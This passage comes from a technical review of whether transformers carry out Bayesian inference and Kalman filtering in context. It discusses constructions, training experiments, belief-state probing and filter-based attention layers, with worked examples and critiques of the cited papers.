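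*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the choice of strategy as a trade-off between loss and complexity. At $M = 2^{15}$, an exact list with eight coefficients per task would contain 262,144 numbers, while the ridge formula requires only the data and a penalty. Consistent with this idea, Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold was lower with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and with a smaller model.

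The effect of longer training is harder to explain. A more accurate list slightly reduces the loss on every training sequence, so if training simply trades loss against complexity, the total reduction should eventually outweigh the list's complexity. Below the threshold, the small models did approach ridge regression at first and then move back towards the list. Above it, they had not moved back after 2 million steps, four times the usual number. Either the reversal takes even longer, or the simple trade-off leaves out another factor.

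### Observations that separate the accounts

The most useful observations come from cases where the candidate algorithms give different answers. Shallow models are one such case, because an optimiser stopped after too few steps leaves a characteristic error. The one-layer results of von Oswald and colleagues favour optimisation for this reason. The exact-inference account predicts no particular error for a model that falls short, though it does describe the solution that deeper models approach.

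How predictions improve from layer to layer can distinguish one optimiser from another, as it did for gradient descent and Newton's method. It also gives evidence about whether a network is filtering, which would mean building each estimate from the one at the previous position. In the network that Fu and colleagues studied, the forecast at a single position kept improving with depth, which looks more like an iterative solver working on all the examples so far than a filter. This evidence is indirect, since they did not test whether later positions reuse estimates from earlier ones.

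Optimisation that runs to convergence without a penalty would fit noisy examples too closely, so its predictions would differ from the Bayesian answer. Testing with noisy examples does not, however, rule out an optimiser whose penalty or stopping point training has adapted to the usual noise level. A stronger test would give one trained model prompts with different noise levels. A model with a single built-in penalty would apply it to every prompt, whereas full Bayesian inference would estimate the noise level from each prompt's examples.

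For a fixed task, the order of the examples does not affect the posterior mean or methods that use the whole prompt at once, such as full-batch gradient descent and Newton's method. Order does affect a single pass of gradient descent with a fixed step size: with a step size of 0.5, it gives 1.50 for the readings 2, 3, 1 and 2.13 for 1, 2, 3. Fu and colleagues found this kind of recency bias in LSTMs, whose forecasts fitted recent examples better than early ones. Transformers retained the early examples better, which is evidence against their using a one-pass gradient method.

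Sensitivity to order can be consistent with Bayesian inference. On GINC, Xie and colleagues found differences of 10–40% in accuracy between orderings of the same four examples. Wakayama and Suzuki note that the best Bayesian forecast can depend on order when the examples in a prompt are not independent. In GINC's training distribution, the hidden state carries over from one token to the next, so the exact posterior may change when the examples swap places. Distinguishing a flawed approximation from correct inference would require comparing the model with the exact posterior for each ordering.

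## Transformers trained to predict dynamical systems

In a linear system with Gaussian noise, no method predicts the next observation better on average than a Kalman filter with the correct equations. Researchers can therefore train a transformer on data from such systems and measure how far its predictions are from the filter's. Because the hidden state changes over time, they can also use the comparison to distinguish filtering from ridge regression.

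### A steady filter in one attention layer

Goel and Bartlett (2024), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, chose the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand so that its estimates follow a Kalman filter's. They start from the filter for one known system, after its gain has settled to a constant. Combining the predict and update steps then gives

$$\hat{x}_t = (A - LH)\,\hat{x}_{t-1} + L\,y_{t-1},$$

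where $\hat{x}_t$ is the prediction of the state from all earlier observations and $L$ is the steady Kalman gain multiplied by $A$.

Their first theorem connects attention to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that averages stored values, giving more weight to those near a query point. With a Gaussian kernel, the weight is the exponential of minus the squared distance. Softmax attention also uses exponential weights, but it computes them from dot products. A squared distance expands into products of coordinates, so a dot product can reproduce it if each token contains those products. Including them makes the token length grow as the square of the number of state and observation components.

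To build a filter, Goel and Bartlett form each token from a past estimate and the observation of the same step. Applying the recursion above to a token gives a candidate $\tilde{x}_i$ for the next state. The layer's output is a weighted average of the last $n$ candidates, with weights

$$\alpha_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\beta\,\lVert \tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_t \rVert^2\right).$$

The newest candidate, $\tilde{x}_t$, is the correct Kalman step from the layer's previous estimate, and a larger $\beta$ gives it more weight. Suppose the newest candidate is 1.5 and the only other one is 1.0. With $\beta = 10$, the older candidate gets 7.6% of the weight and the output is 1.46. With $\beta = 100$, the older candidate's weight is about $10^{-11}$ and the output is 1.50.

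The second theorem states that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a large enough $\beta$ keeps the layer's estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the filter's at all times. A distant candidate gets almost no weight, and a close one hardly changes the average, so each old candidate can move the output by at most $1/\sqrt{2e\beta}$. Errors from earlier steps then shrink toward zero if $A - LH$ is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks every vector toward zero. For the random walk with $Q = R = 1$, $A - LH$ is 0.382. With a window of ten candidates, the proof guarantees an error below 0.01 only if $\beta$ is at least about 480,000.

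At such values, attention mostly picks out the newest candidate, and the fixed matrices do the filtering. With a window of one, the layer is exactly the Kalman recursion. The only property of $L$ that the proof uses is the stability of $A - LH$, so it works equally well for filters with other gains that meet this condition. The theorem does settle whether the softmax would make the estimates drift away from the filter's over time.

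The construction can't learn about a new system from a prompt, because $A$, $H$ and $L$ are part of the weights. It also feeds each estimate back as part of an input token at the next step, which an ordinary forward pass doesn't do. In a standard transformer, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions but not its own earlier outputs, and a language model feeds back only the tokens it produces.

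The layer also does not compute a covariance. The designer has already used the covariance to find $L$, and the resulting gain is correct only once the filter has settled. For the random walk with a prior variance of 4, the first gain should be 0.83, but the layer uses the settled gain of 0.62. Kiruluta's covariance contraction would happen in these early steps. If the state never moves, the settled gain is zero, so in one dimension $A - LH = 1$, which is not stable, and the theorem does not cover this case.

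### The full recursion in transformer operations

Akram and Vikalo instead write out the whole Kalman recursion, including the covariance, in operations that transformer layers can approximate. The prompt describes the system, so the weights don't have to change for a new system. The first columns of the prompt contain $A$, $Q$ and the measurement noise variance, and later columns alternate between a measurement vector $H_t$ and a reading $y_t$. Extra columns serve as working memory, and the covariance starts as an identity matrix.

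The program carries out the predict and update steps in 17 operations per reading. When each reading is a single number, computing the gain requires dividing by a number rather than inverting a matrix. When several sensors have independent noise, the program processes their readings one after another.

The arithmetic relies on standard parts of GPT-2's architecture. One of them is the GeLU, a smooth function that each layer applies to its internal numbers. For small inputs it is close to a straight line plus a square, which makes multiplication possible:

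$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\text{GeLU}(x+y) - \text{GeLU}(x) - \text{GeLU}(y)\big].$$

For 0.1 and 0.2 this gives 0.0195 instead of 0.02. Shrinking the inputs and then rescaling the result reduces the error. Layer normalisation, which puts a layer's numbers on a common scale, provides division.

Akram and Vikalo describe this as a proof of what a transformer can represent, with no guarantee that training will find the same method. Their trained network almost certainly does something else on long prompts, because its 32 layers are too few for 40 updates in sequence. To use all 40 readings, it must combine them in a more parallel way. Akyürek and colleagues' network was likewise too shallow for their construction, which processes one example at a time.

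### What training produces

For their experiments on linear systems, Akram and Vikalo trained this GPT-2-style network on random systems with an eight-component state, drawing new matrices for every example. In one family of systems, $A$ is a blend of the identity and a random orthonormal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state, so parts of the state can persist indefinitely. Training made no progress on systems with no identity component, so they phased these in over 50,000 steps. In the other family, $A$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the influence of old states fades.

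They measured the ordinary squared error and the mean squared prediction difference on test batches of 5,000 random examples. The latter compares two methods' predictions on the same prompts without using the true outcome. It is more informative here because two methods can have equal average errors but disagree on individual prompts.

In the first family, the transformer's predictions were closest to the Kalman filter's. In the second, its predictions from short prompts were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent, which treats the state as fixed and corrects its estimate a little after each reading. As the prompts grew longer, the transformer's predictions moved towards the Kalman filter's. Akram and Vikalo tuned the step size of gradient descent and the penalty of ridge regression to match the transformer as closely as possible, but they did not tune the Kalman filter this way.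 Its closer match is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if the other methods had not been tuned.

However, both baselines assume a constant state, and a method that ignores the dynamics should do badly here. Outperforming them shows that the transformer uses the dynamics, but not that it updates a state estimate one reading at a time. In a linear-Gaussian system, the Kalman prediction is also a weighted sum of all past readings, and a network could compute those weights directly.

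Akram and Vikalo also removed information from the prompt. Removing the noise covariances $Q$ and $R$ hardly changed performance. The transformer may not have inferred them, though, because the noise levels always came from the same narrow range and assuming a typical value might have been good enough. When $A$ was removed as well, the transformer's predictions on eight-component systems were closest to those of gradient descent. On two-component systems, they approached those of a Kalman filter that still had all the parameters. $A$ has 64 unknown entries in an eight-component system but only four in a two-component one, and the prompt has at most 40 single-number readings, so even an ideal method would struggle with the larger system. When they removed the measurement vectors too, the error rose sharply.

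The paper compares the two-component result to a dual Kalman filter, which alternates between estimating the state and the entries of $A$, and sketches how a transformer could run one. The experiment doesn't show which method the network uses.

### Curved systems and the size of the network

For nonlinear systems, Akram and Vikalo compared the transformer with the extended Kalman filter and with a particle filter, which represents the posterior by a large set of weighted simulated states. In one test, a two-component state followed the nonlinear equation $x_{t+1} = A\tanh(2x_t) + q_t$. The table gives the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each method after 40 readings.

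| Transformer layers | Extended Kalman filter | Particle filter | Gradient descent, step size 0.01 | Ridge regression, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.028 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.397 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.427 | 0.319 |

The closest match was gradient descent at one layer, ridge regression at two, and the particle filter at four or more. Width had a similar effect. An eight-layer network with eight numbers per token was closest to gradient descent, at 0.283, while one with 512 was closest to the particle filter, at 0.034. Akyürek and colleagues found that the closest match also changed with depth on static regression, so anyone claiming that "transformers filter" needs to specify the size of the network.

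At every depth, the transformers' predictions were closer to the particle filter's than to the extended Kalman filter's. With enough simulated states, a particle filter approaches the exact posterior, while the extended filter keeps the error from its linear approximation. The larger networks therefore seem to approximate the best prediction without the errors specific to the extended filter. This matters for Kiruluta's proposal, which models nonlinear adaptation with an extended Kalman filter.

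A harder test was to track a turning target from noisy readings of its distance and direction. The transformer had a lower error than both classical filters, even though the prompt did not include the turn rate. Its training may have helped, because every simulated target started with a turn rate close to −0.053, with a standard deviation of at most 0.016. Neither classical filter is exact on this problem, so the transformer's lower error doesn't mean it did better than the optimum.

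### Learning an unknown system from its outputs

In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the transformer only past observations. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on 20,000 systems, each with ten state components and five outputs, and tested it on 1,000 new systems from the same distribution. After about 20 steps, its prediction error matched that of a Kalman filter with the correct equations. The filter did not need this initial period because it did not have to infer the system first.

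The systems were easier to predict than their ten state components might suggest. Balim and colleagues filled $A$ with random numbers between 0 and 1, then scaled it so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95. A positive ten-by-ten matrix of this kind typically has one eigenvalue near 5 and the rest around 1 or smaller. After scaling, the state keeps 95% of its value from step to step in one direction and roughly a fifth or less in the others, so most of what can be predicted from the past depends on the state's component in that one direction.

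Results were worse on a family with more varied memory. When $A$ had zeros below its diagonal, the transformer found it harder to match the Kalman filter, even though it had trained on this family. Such matrices can amplify a disturbance before it fades. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A disturbance of size 1 in the second component has its largest effect on the first component, about 3.9, some ten steps later. The effect is still about 0.29 after fifty steps, so predicting the outputs requires information from far back in the prompt. Balim and colleagues suggest that longer prompts might help.

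They also prove that the average error from training on $M$ systems for $T$ steps shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{MT}$, under assumptions that include stable dynamics. This error is measured relative to the best transformer of the same design, and the theorem does not bound the gap between that transformer and a Kalman filter.

In a further test, the system changed abruptly after 50 steps. The transformer recovered its earlier accuracy only around step 100, much more slowly than it had learned the original system. Balim and colleagues attribute the delay to the old system's data remaining in the prompt. Correct Bayesian inference would also recover slowly if the training systems never changed, since the prior would then give no reason to discard old evidence.

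### Another algorithm with nearly the same predictions

An autoregression, which predicts the next value from a fixed weighted sum of the last few observations, can come close to a Kalman filter's predictions without a hidden state or covariance. For the random walk with $Q = R = 1$, the latest five observations have 99.2% of the total weight once the gain has settled, so an autoregression on those five predicts almost as well as the filter. No short window is enough for estimating a fixed quantity, because every reading stays equally informative.

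Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, use this shortcut to analyse a single layer of linear attention. The layer sees a series of noisy outputs from an unknown system and predicts the next one. With a window of one observation, they prove that the weights with the lowest average loss carry out one gradient descent step on

$$\frac{1}{2(T-2)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\left(y_{t+1} - w\,y_t\right)^2,$$

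starting from $w = 0$. Von Oswald and colleagues had shown the same kind of step for static regression. The proof is harder here because each observation depends on all the earlier ones.

Suppose the outputs so far are 4, 2 and 1. The average product of neighbouring values is $(8 + 2)/2 = 5$, so a step of size 0.05 gives $w = 0.25$ and a forecast of 0.25. Least squares would give $w = 0.5$ and a forecast of 0.5. The step size is part of the trained weights, so it suits values of the size typical in training. If every output were doubled, the same layer would compute $w = 1$, even though the relation between neighbouring values would be the same.

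Vladarean and colleagues have no such theorem for larger windows, so they examined trained weights for windows of two to four observations. The weights resembled two steps of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that rescales the problem and chooses each new search direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. The match is not exact, because the layer uses a fixed direction where conjugate gradient would compute one from the prompt. With a window of four, the cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.88 in one set of systems and 0.93 in another, where 1 would mean identical directions. The layer also adds a fixed correction that the standard method lacks. Vladarean and colleagues call these tests preliminary.

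Vladarean and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the accuracy that Balim and colleagues observed. They cite an earlier theorem that, for any finite family of linear systems, an autoregression with a long enough window predicts nearly as well as the best Kalman filter in the family. A transformer that fitted such an autoregression to the prompt could therefore reach Kalman-level accuracy without tracking a state. They also cite a 2025 construction by Cole and colleagues that estimates $A$ from the whole prompt with an iterative solver. The construction's depth grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so it does not need a layer per reading, but it assumes direct access to the states.

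The explanation is still a hypothesis. The window-one theorem requires $A$ and $-A$ to be equally likely, so it does not apply to the positive matrices in Balim and colleagues' main test. It also covers only one layer without a softmax, while their model had 12 ordinary layers. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by comparing a trained network with a windowed autoregression and a Kalman filter on systems where the latter two make different predictions, such as those with very long memory.

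### Tests outside the training distribution

After training, Akram and Vikalo changed the systems in two tests. In the first, they drew measurement entries uniformly between 0 and 3 instead of from a standard Gaussian, which raises the average squared entry from 1 to 3. In the second, they switched from one family of $A$ matrices to the other. The transformer's predictions stayed close to the Kalman filter's in both tests. The prompt still listed the new matrices, so the tests show that the network can use unfamiliar parameters but don't show that it can infer them.

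Balim and colleagues' model, which had to infer the system, was less robust. They trained it with both noise variances at 0.1, and when they tested it at other levels, its predictions got worse relative to the Kalman filter's, especially when the noise increased. If both variances grow by the same factor and the initial state is known, as it was here, the Kalman gain does not change, because the factor cancels between $P^-$ and $S$. The optimal predictions then scale with the data. A network that had learned a general filtering rule should handle this change, so the failure suggests that the model's rule depends on the scale of its training data, as the single gradient step above does.

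Newer tests compare transformers with selective state-space models, a type of neural network that includes Mamba. The hidden state of such a network is its memory, which need not correspond to the state of the system it predicts. At each step, the network scales down its old memory and adds new input, by amounts that depend on the current input. The computation per step does not grow with the length of the sequence, as it does in a transformer, where attention compares each new token with all earlier ones.

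*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (Tang, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares a selective state-space network with a small GPT-2-style transformer, both trained on outputs from 10,000 random linear systems. Both made stable predictions on new systems after a short delay, and the Kalman filter had the lowest error, as theory requires. When the system changed halfway through a test sequence, which never happened in training, the state-space network recovered faster than the transformer and reached a lower error. The Kalman filter did badly after the change because Tang and colleagues left it with the old equations; a filter with the new ones would again have been optimal.

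The models were trained on sequences of 30 steps and tested on sequences of 50. After step 30, the transformer's error rose while the state-space network's stayed fairly steady. The rise may have little to do with filtering, because standard GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for positions beyond 30 would have received no training. A transformer that encodes position differently could behave differently.

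The transformer's working layers were probably smaller than the state-space network, although Tang and colleagues count 3.3 million weights in the transformer and 662,000 in the state-space network. Two GPT-2 layers of width 64 contain only about 100,000 weights. Most of the transformer's total probably comes from GPT-2's standard table of 50,257 word vectors, which would add 3.2 million weights at that width and is not needed for numerical prediction.

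Tang and colleagues also prove that the effect of a single disturbance on a stable state-space network's prediction error fades exponentially, apart from a polynomial factor, whereas the corresponding bound for transformers falls only as one over the elapsed time. They conclude that the excess error from training also shrinks exponentially with sequence length, but their formula does not support this. It contains a constant term divided by $\sqrt{MT}$, so the bound falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{MT}$, the same rate as for transformers apart from logarithmic factors.

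### From dynamical systems to text

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training distribution, and the loss rewarded the predictions they were looking for. A network that trains well on linear-Gaussian data has to approach the Kalman filter's outputs when the prompt specifies the system. Training on text pushes a model towards the best predictions for text, and nobody has shown that those follow a linear-Gaussian model. Vladarean and colleagues cite earlier work that models language as a dynamical system, which makes the setting relevant to language but doesn't make a Kalman filter optimal for it.

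Researchers who simulate a system know its $A$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, so they can calculate the right prediction for every prompt and compare the transformer's output with it. Text also has no known values for these matrices, so researchers testing a language model would have to choose them. A mismatch could then mean either that the model does not filter or that the choices were wrong.

The hidden quantities also differ. In Kiruluta's proposal, the filter's state is the task. In Akram and Vikalo's main experiments, the prompt specifies the task by listing the system's matrices, and the network estimates the system's changing state. The unknown system in Balim and colleagues' experiments is a closer counterpart to a language model's task. Predictions there depend on products of unknown quantities, such as $A$ and the state, so exact inference about the system is not a Kalman filter, although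 the predictions approach those of a Kalman filter given enough data.

These networks output a single prediction at each step. Training with squared error rewards an accurate mean but does not directly reward an accurate variance. A network could therefore match the Kalman filter's predictions at every step without computing the posterior covariance.

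## Whether a transformer carries a running estimate and its uncertainty

A Kalman filter can discard each reading after using it, because the mean and covariance summarise everything the readings imply about the state. For a ten-component state, the mean and covariance take 65 numbers, however long the series. A transformer instead keeps the data, storing a key and a value for each token in every attention layer, and later tokens can attend to all of them. It can therefore compute its answer from scratch at each position, without passing an estimate along.

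This difference in storage does not rule out filtering, because a parallel calculation over stored tokens can give the same mean and covariance as a recursion.

### Computing a filter in parallel

For a fixed state, the posterior depends on the examples only through two sums, $\sum H_k^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}H_k$ and $\sum H_k^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}y_k$. For the earlier readings of 2, 3 and 1, an attention head that weights them equally returns their average, 2. Multiplying by the count gives the sum, 6, and the sum and the count give the same posterior mean and variance as before, 1.85 and 0.31. Softmax attention produces averages, so the network has to get the count from elsewhere, such as the token's position. Every position can do this calculation at the same time, because the calculation doesn't use the previous position's estimate.

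If the state moves, these sums are no longer enough, but Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026) show in *Kalman Linear Attention* that the filter's steps can still be grouped. For a one-number state that is multiplied by $a$ at each step, let $\lambda = 1/P$ be the precision and $\phi = H^2/R$ the precision that a reading adds. Predicting and updating then change the precision to

$$\lambda_t = \frac{(1 + Q\phi)\,\lambda_{t-1} + a^2\phi}{Q\,\lambda_{t-1} + a^2}.$$

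This is a Möbius transformation, a ratio of two linear expressions. Applying two of them in a row is equivalent to multiplying the 2×2 matrices of their coefficients. For the random walk with $Q = R = 1$, one step and two steps correspond to

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a prior precision of 0.25, the second matrix gives a posterior precision of (1.25 + 3)/(0.75 + 2) = 1.545, or a variance of 0.647. The step-by-step filter reached the same variance after two readings.

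Because matrix products can be grouped in any way that keeps their order, a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This parallel scan combines 1,024 steps in ten rounds. Once the precisions are known, a second scan gives the means. Shaj and colleagues credit Särkkä and García-Fernández with an earlier parallel filter, from 2020, that needed a more elaborate representation of each step.

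Akram and Vikalo's 32-layer network was too shallow to perform 40 updates one after another, but a scan would combine them in six rounds. This weakens the argument from depth, because a network too shallow to run the textbook recursion over a long prompt might still compute exactly the same result.

### What a fixed number of layers limits

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of consecutive operations in one forward pass does not grow with the prompt. This matters for tasks that combine many steps whose order affects the result. In a test that Shaj and colleagues take from Merrill and colleagues (2024), each token stands for one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network has to track the combined rearrangement. Counting the tokens of each kind doesn't help, because the same rearrangements applied in a different order usually give a different result. Shaj and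 colleagues report that attention and linear state-space networks need more layers as the sequence gets longer, while their filter-based design needs only one or two blocks.

Most Kalman filters are easier to approximate than the rearrangement task, where missing a single early token can spoil the answer. A stable filter gives older readings less and less weight, so a network that uses only a short window of readings can come close to it. When the state is fixed, the estimate depends on the whole prompt, but only through sums. We therefore can't tell from depth alone whether a trained transformer tracks an estimate and its uncertainty, so researchers have looked for both in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

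### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from small hidden Markov models. For these models they could calculate the correct posterior over the hidden states after any sequence. If the row of probabilities $\eta$ is the posterior so far, then the next token $x$ changes it to

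$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf 1}.$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. This update is the discrete counterpart of the Kalman recursion. It needs no separate covariance, because the probabilities already express the uncertainty. Shai and colleagues call $\eta$ a belief state.

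One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" could be at either of two equally likely points in the cycle, one followed by a 0 and the other by a 1. Both observers give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but the first knows the hidden state, while the second has one bit of uncertainty about it. A network that kept only its next-token forecast would lose this difference, which affects the forecasts for later tokens.

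The main experiment used a process with three hidden states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its 64 values at the final layer to the correct belief states. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fit sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from merely fitting many numbers to a chosen shape.

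In a second process, each pair of random bits is followed by a third bit that depends on whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token forecast. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). Here the fit required combining activations from all the layers. The final layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states, which is reasonable because that layer is used only to predict the next token.

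Unlike the task-vector experiments, these results cover uncertainty as well as the estimate. But each transformer was trained on a single process, so it could store that process's rules in its weights and had no new task to infer from the prompt. A linear fit also can't show how the transformer computed the belief state at a position, so it may be recalculating it from all the earlier tokens instead of updating the previous one.

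### Networks tested against a known posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, changed the rules with every sequence, so their networks had to use the prompt. Because the networks output probabilities, training rewarded the right spread as well as the right average.

In the first task, each sequence comes from a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. When the network predicts the $k$-th output, $21 - k$ outputs are still possible and equally likely, so the correct entropy is $\log_2(21 - k)$. This falls from 4.32 bits for the first output to 1 bit for the nineteenth. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ pairings, too many to memorise. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights came within 0.003 bits of the correct entropy on average.

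The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Agarwal and colleagues drew new transition and emission probabilities for each sequence and listed them at the start of the prompt. A nine-layer transformer had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether networks could retrieve one of 16 stored pairs when given its cue, and compared four architectures. One of these, an MLP, receives the whole context at once but has no attention or recurrence.

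| Network | Pairing task, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Lookup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

On the pairing task, the LSTM and Mamba did almost as well as the transformer, although they carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. The task requires only a record of which outputs have appeared, so a small error doesn't show whether a model keeps a running summary or searches the stored tokens again each time. Mamba was better than the transformer at filtering but worse at lookup, where keeping every token helps.

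The transformer's filtering error in this comparison is about 650 times the error in the separate experiment. The two networks were nearly the same size, and the paper explains only that the more accurate one was optimised for the task. It also describes the training target as the next symbol in one passage and as the posterior over hidden states in another. Training on the posterior would directly teach the network to output a belief state, which would make the result less surprising.

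On sequences of 50 observations, the accurate transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits. Agarwal and colleagues go too far in taking the smooth rise, with no jump at the training length, as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The average error grew almost 400-fold, and nine layers can't perform 50 updates in sequence. A calculation over recent symbols could also come close to the correct posterior, because an old state's influence tends to fade quickly under the random transition matrices. Their second-largest eigenvalue is typically around 0.4, so only about 1% of that influence is left after five steps.

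A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on sequences of length 50, which suggests that the network relies on repeated access to the prompt.

Another task, linear regression with three coefficients and six examples, is the closest to a Kalman filter for a fixed state. The transformer's predicted distribution had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact one, compared with 0.22 for an MLP. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The correct predictive variance, $HPH^{\mathsf T} + R$, changes with the query, so a close match requires at least the part of the posterior covariance $P$ that affects that query. Agarwal and colleagues leave Kalman filtering with a moving state to future work.

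In the pairing task, the transformer's attention outputs lay along a curve ordered by posterior entropy. A linear fit to the activations in Mamba's final layer explained only 40% of the variation in posterior entropy, even though Mamba was the best filter in the comparison. A network can evidently use evidence well without storing its uncertainty in a form that a linear fit fully recovers.

### The same geometry in pretrained models

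In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for similar patterns in ordinary language models. They gave the models prompts with up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. From the last layer's activations, they extracted the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most across prompts. In four models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between position along this direction and the entropy from a Bayesian calculation was about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was 0.03.

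As a control, they shuffled the labels among the words in each prompt. The systematic movement along the entropy direction largely disappeared, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain it. But their formula for the posterior depends only on how many labels of each kind the prompt contains, which shuffling doesn't change. The control therefore conflicts with the Bayesian calculation it was meant to support. The paper also reports inconsistent numbers for Pythia-410M on mixed prompts. The main direction explains 79.6% of the variation according to one table, but 12–25% according to a later passage.

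In Pythia-410M, Agarwal and colleagues then intervened on the entropy direction. If $v$ is a value vector and $u$ a vector of length one along that direction, the intervention replaces $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v - (v \cdot u)\,u.$$

In single-layer tests, removing $u$ reduced the correlation between position along $u$ and the model's predictive entropy from about 0.3 to nearly zero, while removing a random direction had little effect on it. This difference mostly follows from the operation itself, because removing $u$ makes $\tilde v \cdot u$ zero for every prompt.

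Removing the entropy direction at five layers changed the model's error relative to the Bayesian entropy by less than 1%, and removing random directions slightly improved its calibration. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a readout of a calculation spread over many parts of the network. The result is evidence that calibration on this task does not depend on that one direction. The model may still use uncertainty stored elsewhere, because the residual stream carries information past the edited vectors and other directions may contain copies.

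### Reading an uncertainty and using it

In a Kalman filter, the uncertainty sets the gain, but a network may not use it that way even if researchers can decode an uncertainty from its activations. In the earlier example of a fixed quantity, the variance depends only on the number of readings, so anyone who can decode that number can calculate the variance, whether or not the network does.

An experiment could test the connection by changing the represented uncertainty and leaving the estimate alone. Suppose a network has read 2, 3 and 1, and represents an estimate of 1.85 and a variance of 0.31. The experimenter edits its activations to represent a variance of 0.80, then supplies a fourth reading of 5. If the network uses the variance to set its gain, its estimate should move to 3.25. If it recalculates from the stored readings, it should give 2.59, the same as without the edit. The edit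 must be made below the layer that combines the new reading with the old estimate, because later positions can use only what lower layers computed.

The intervention on Pythia-410M came fairly close to this, but it measured calibration over whole prompts rather than whether a change in represented uncertainty altered the response to the next example.

### A filter over tokens

*Kalman Linear Attention* also introduces a layer in which uncertainty controls the update by design. It can replace attention in a language model. Each token supplies a value $v_t$, a key $k_t$ and a precision $\Lambda_t$ for the value, and the layer treats $v_t$ as a noisy measurement of $k_t$ times its hidden state. The precision $\lambda_t$ follows the Möbius rule above, with $\phi_t = k_t^2\Lambda_t$, and the mean follows

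$$\mu_t = a\left(1 - \frac{k_t^2\Lambda_t}{\lambda_t}\right)\mu_{t-1} + \frac{k_t\Lambda_t}{\lambda_t}\,v_t.$$

A token therefore has less effect when the accumulated precision is large relative to the token's own. The layer filters each component of the state separately, so it does not track covariances between components. Training determines the decay $a$, the process noise, and how a token's content sets its key, value and precision.

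Shaj and colleagues tested language models with 45 million and 180 million weights on eight commonsense benchmarks. Among the hybrids of attention and state-space layers they compared, the one that replaced only the final attention layer with their filter had the best average accuracy.

The layer's precision controls its updates but isn't necessarily an accurate measure of uncertainty. Multiplying every precision by ten and dividing the process noise by ten leaves all the means unchanged, because they depend only on ratios of precisions. One of the two training losses uses only the means, so it doesn't penalize such an error. The other uses the likelihood of the output under the whole posterior, so it also trains the variances directly.

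### A filter over layers

Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*, keep attention and run a filter from layer to layer at each token position. In an ordinary transformer, an attention layer adds its whole output $e$ to the hidden state $h$. Their version gives the hidden state a precision $\lambda$ and the attention output a precision $\lambda^{\text{obs}}$, and adds only part of the output:

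$$K = \frac{\lambda^{\text{obs}}}{\lambda + \lambda^{\text{obs}}}, \qquad h' = h + K e, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \lambda^{\text{obs}}.$$

With $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda^{\text{obs}} = 1$, the layer adds a quarter of the attention output. The output gets a high precision when the tokens it draws on have similar values, and tokens with low precision receive less attention. The feedforward network then changes the precision to

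$$\lambda'' = \left(\frac{(1 + J)^2}{\lambda'} + Q\right)^{-1},$$

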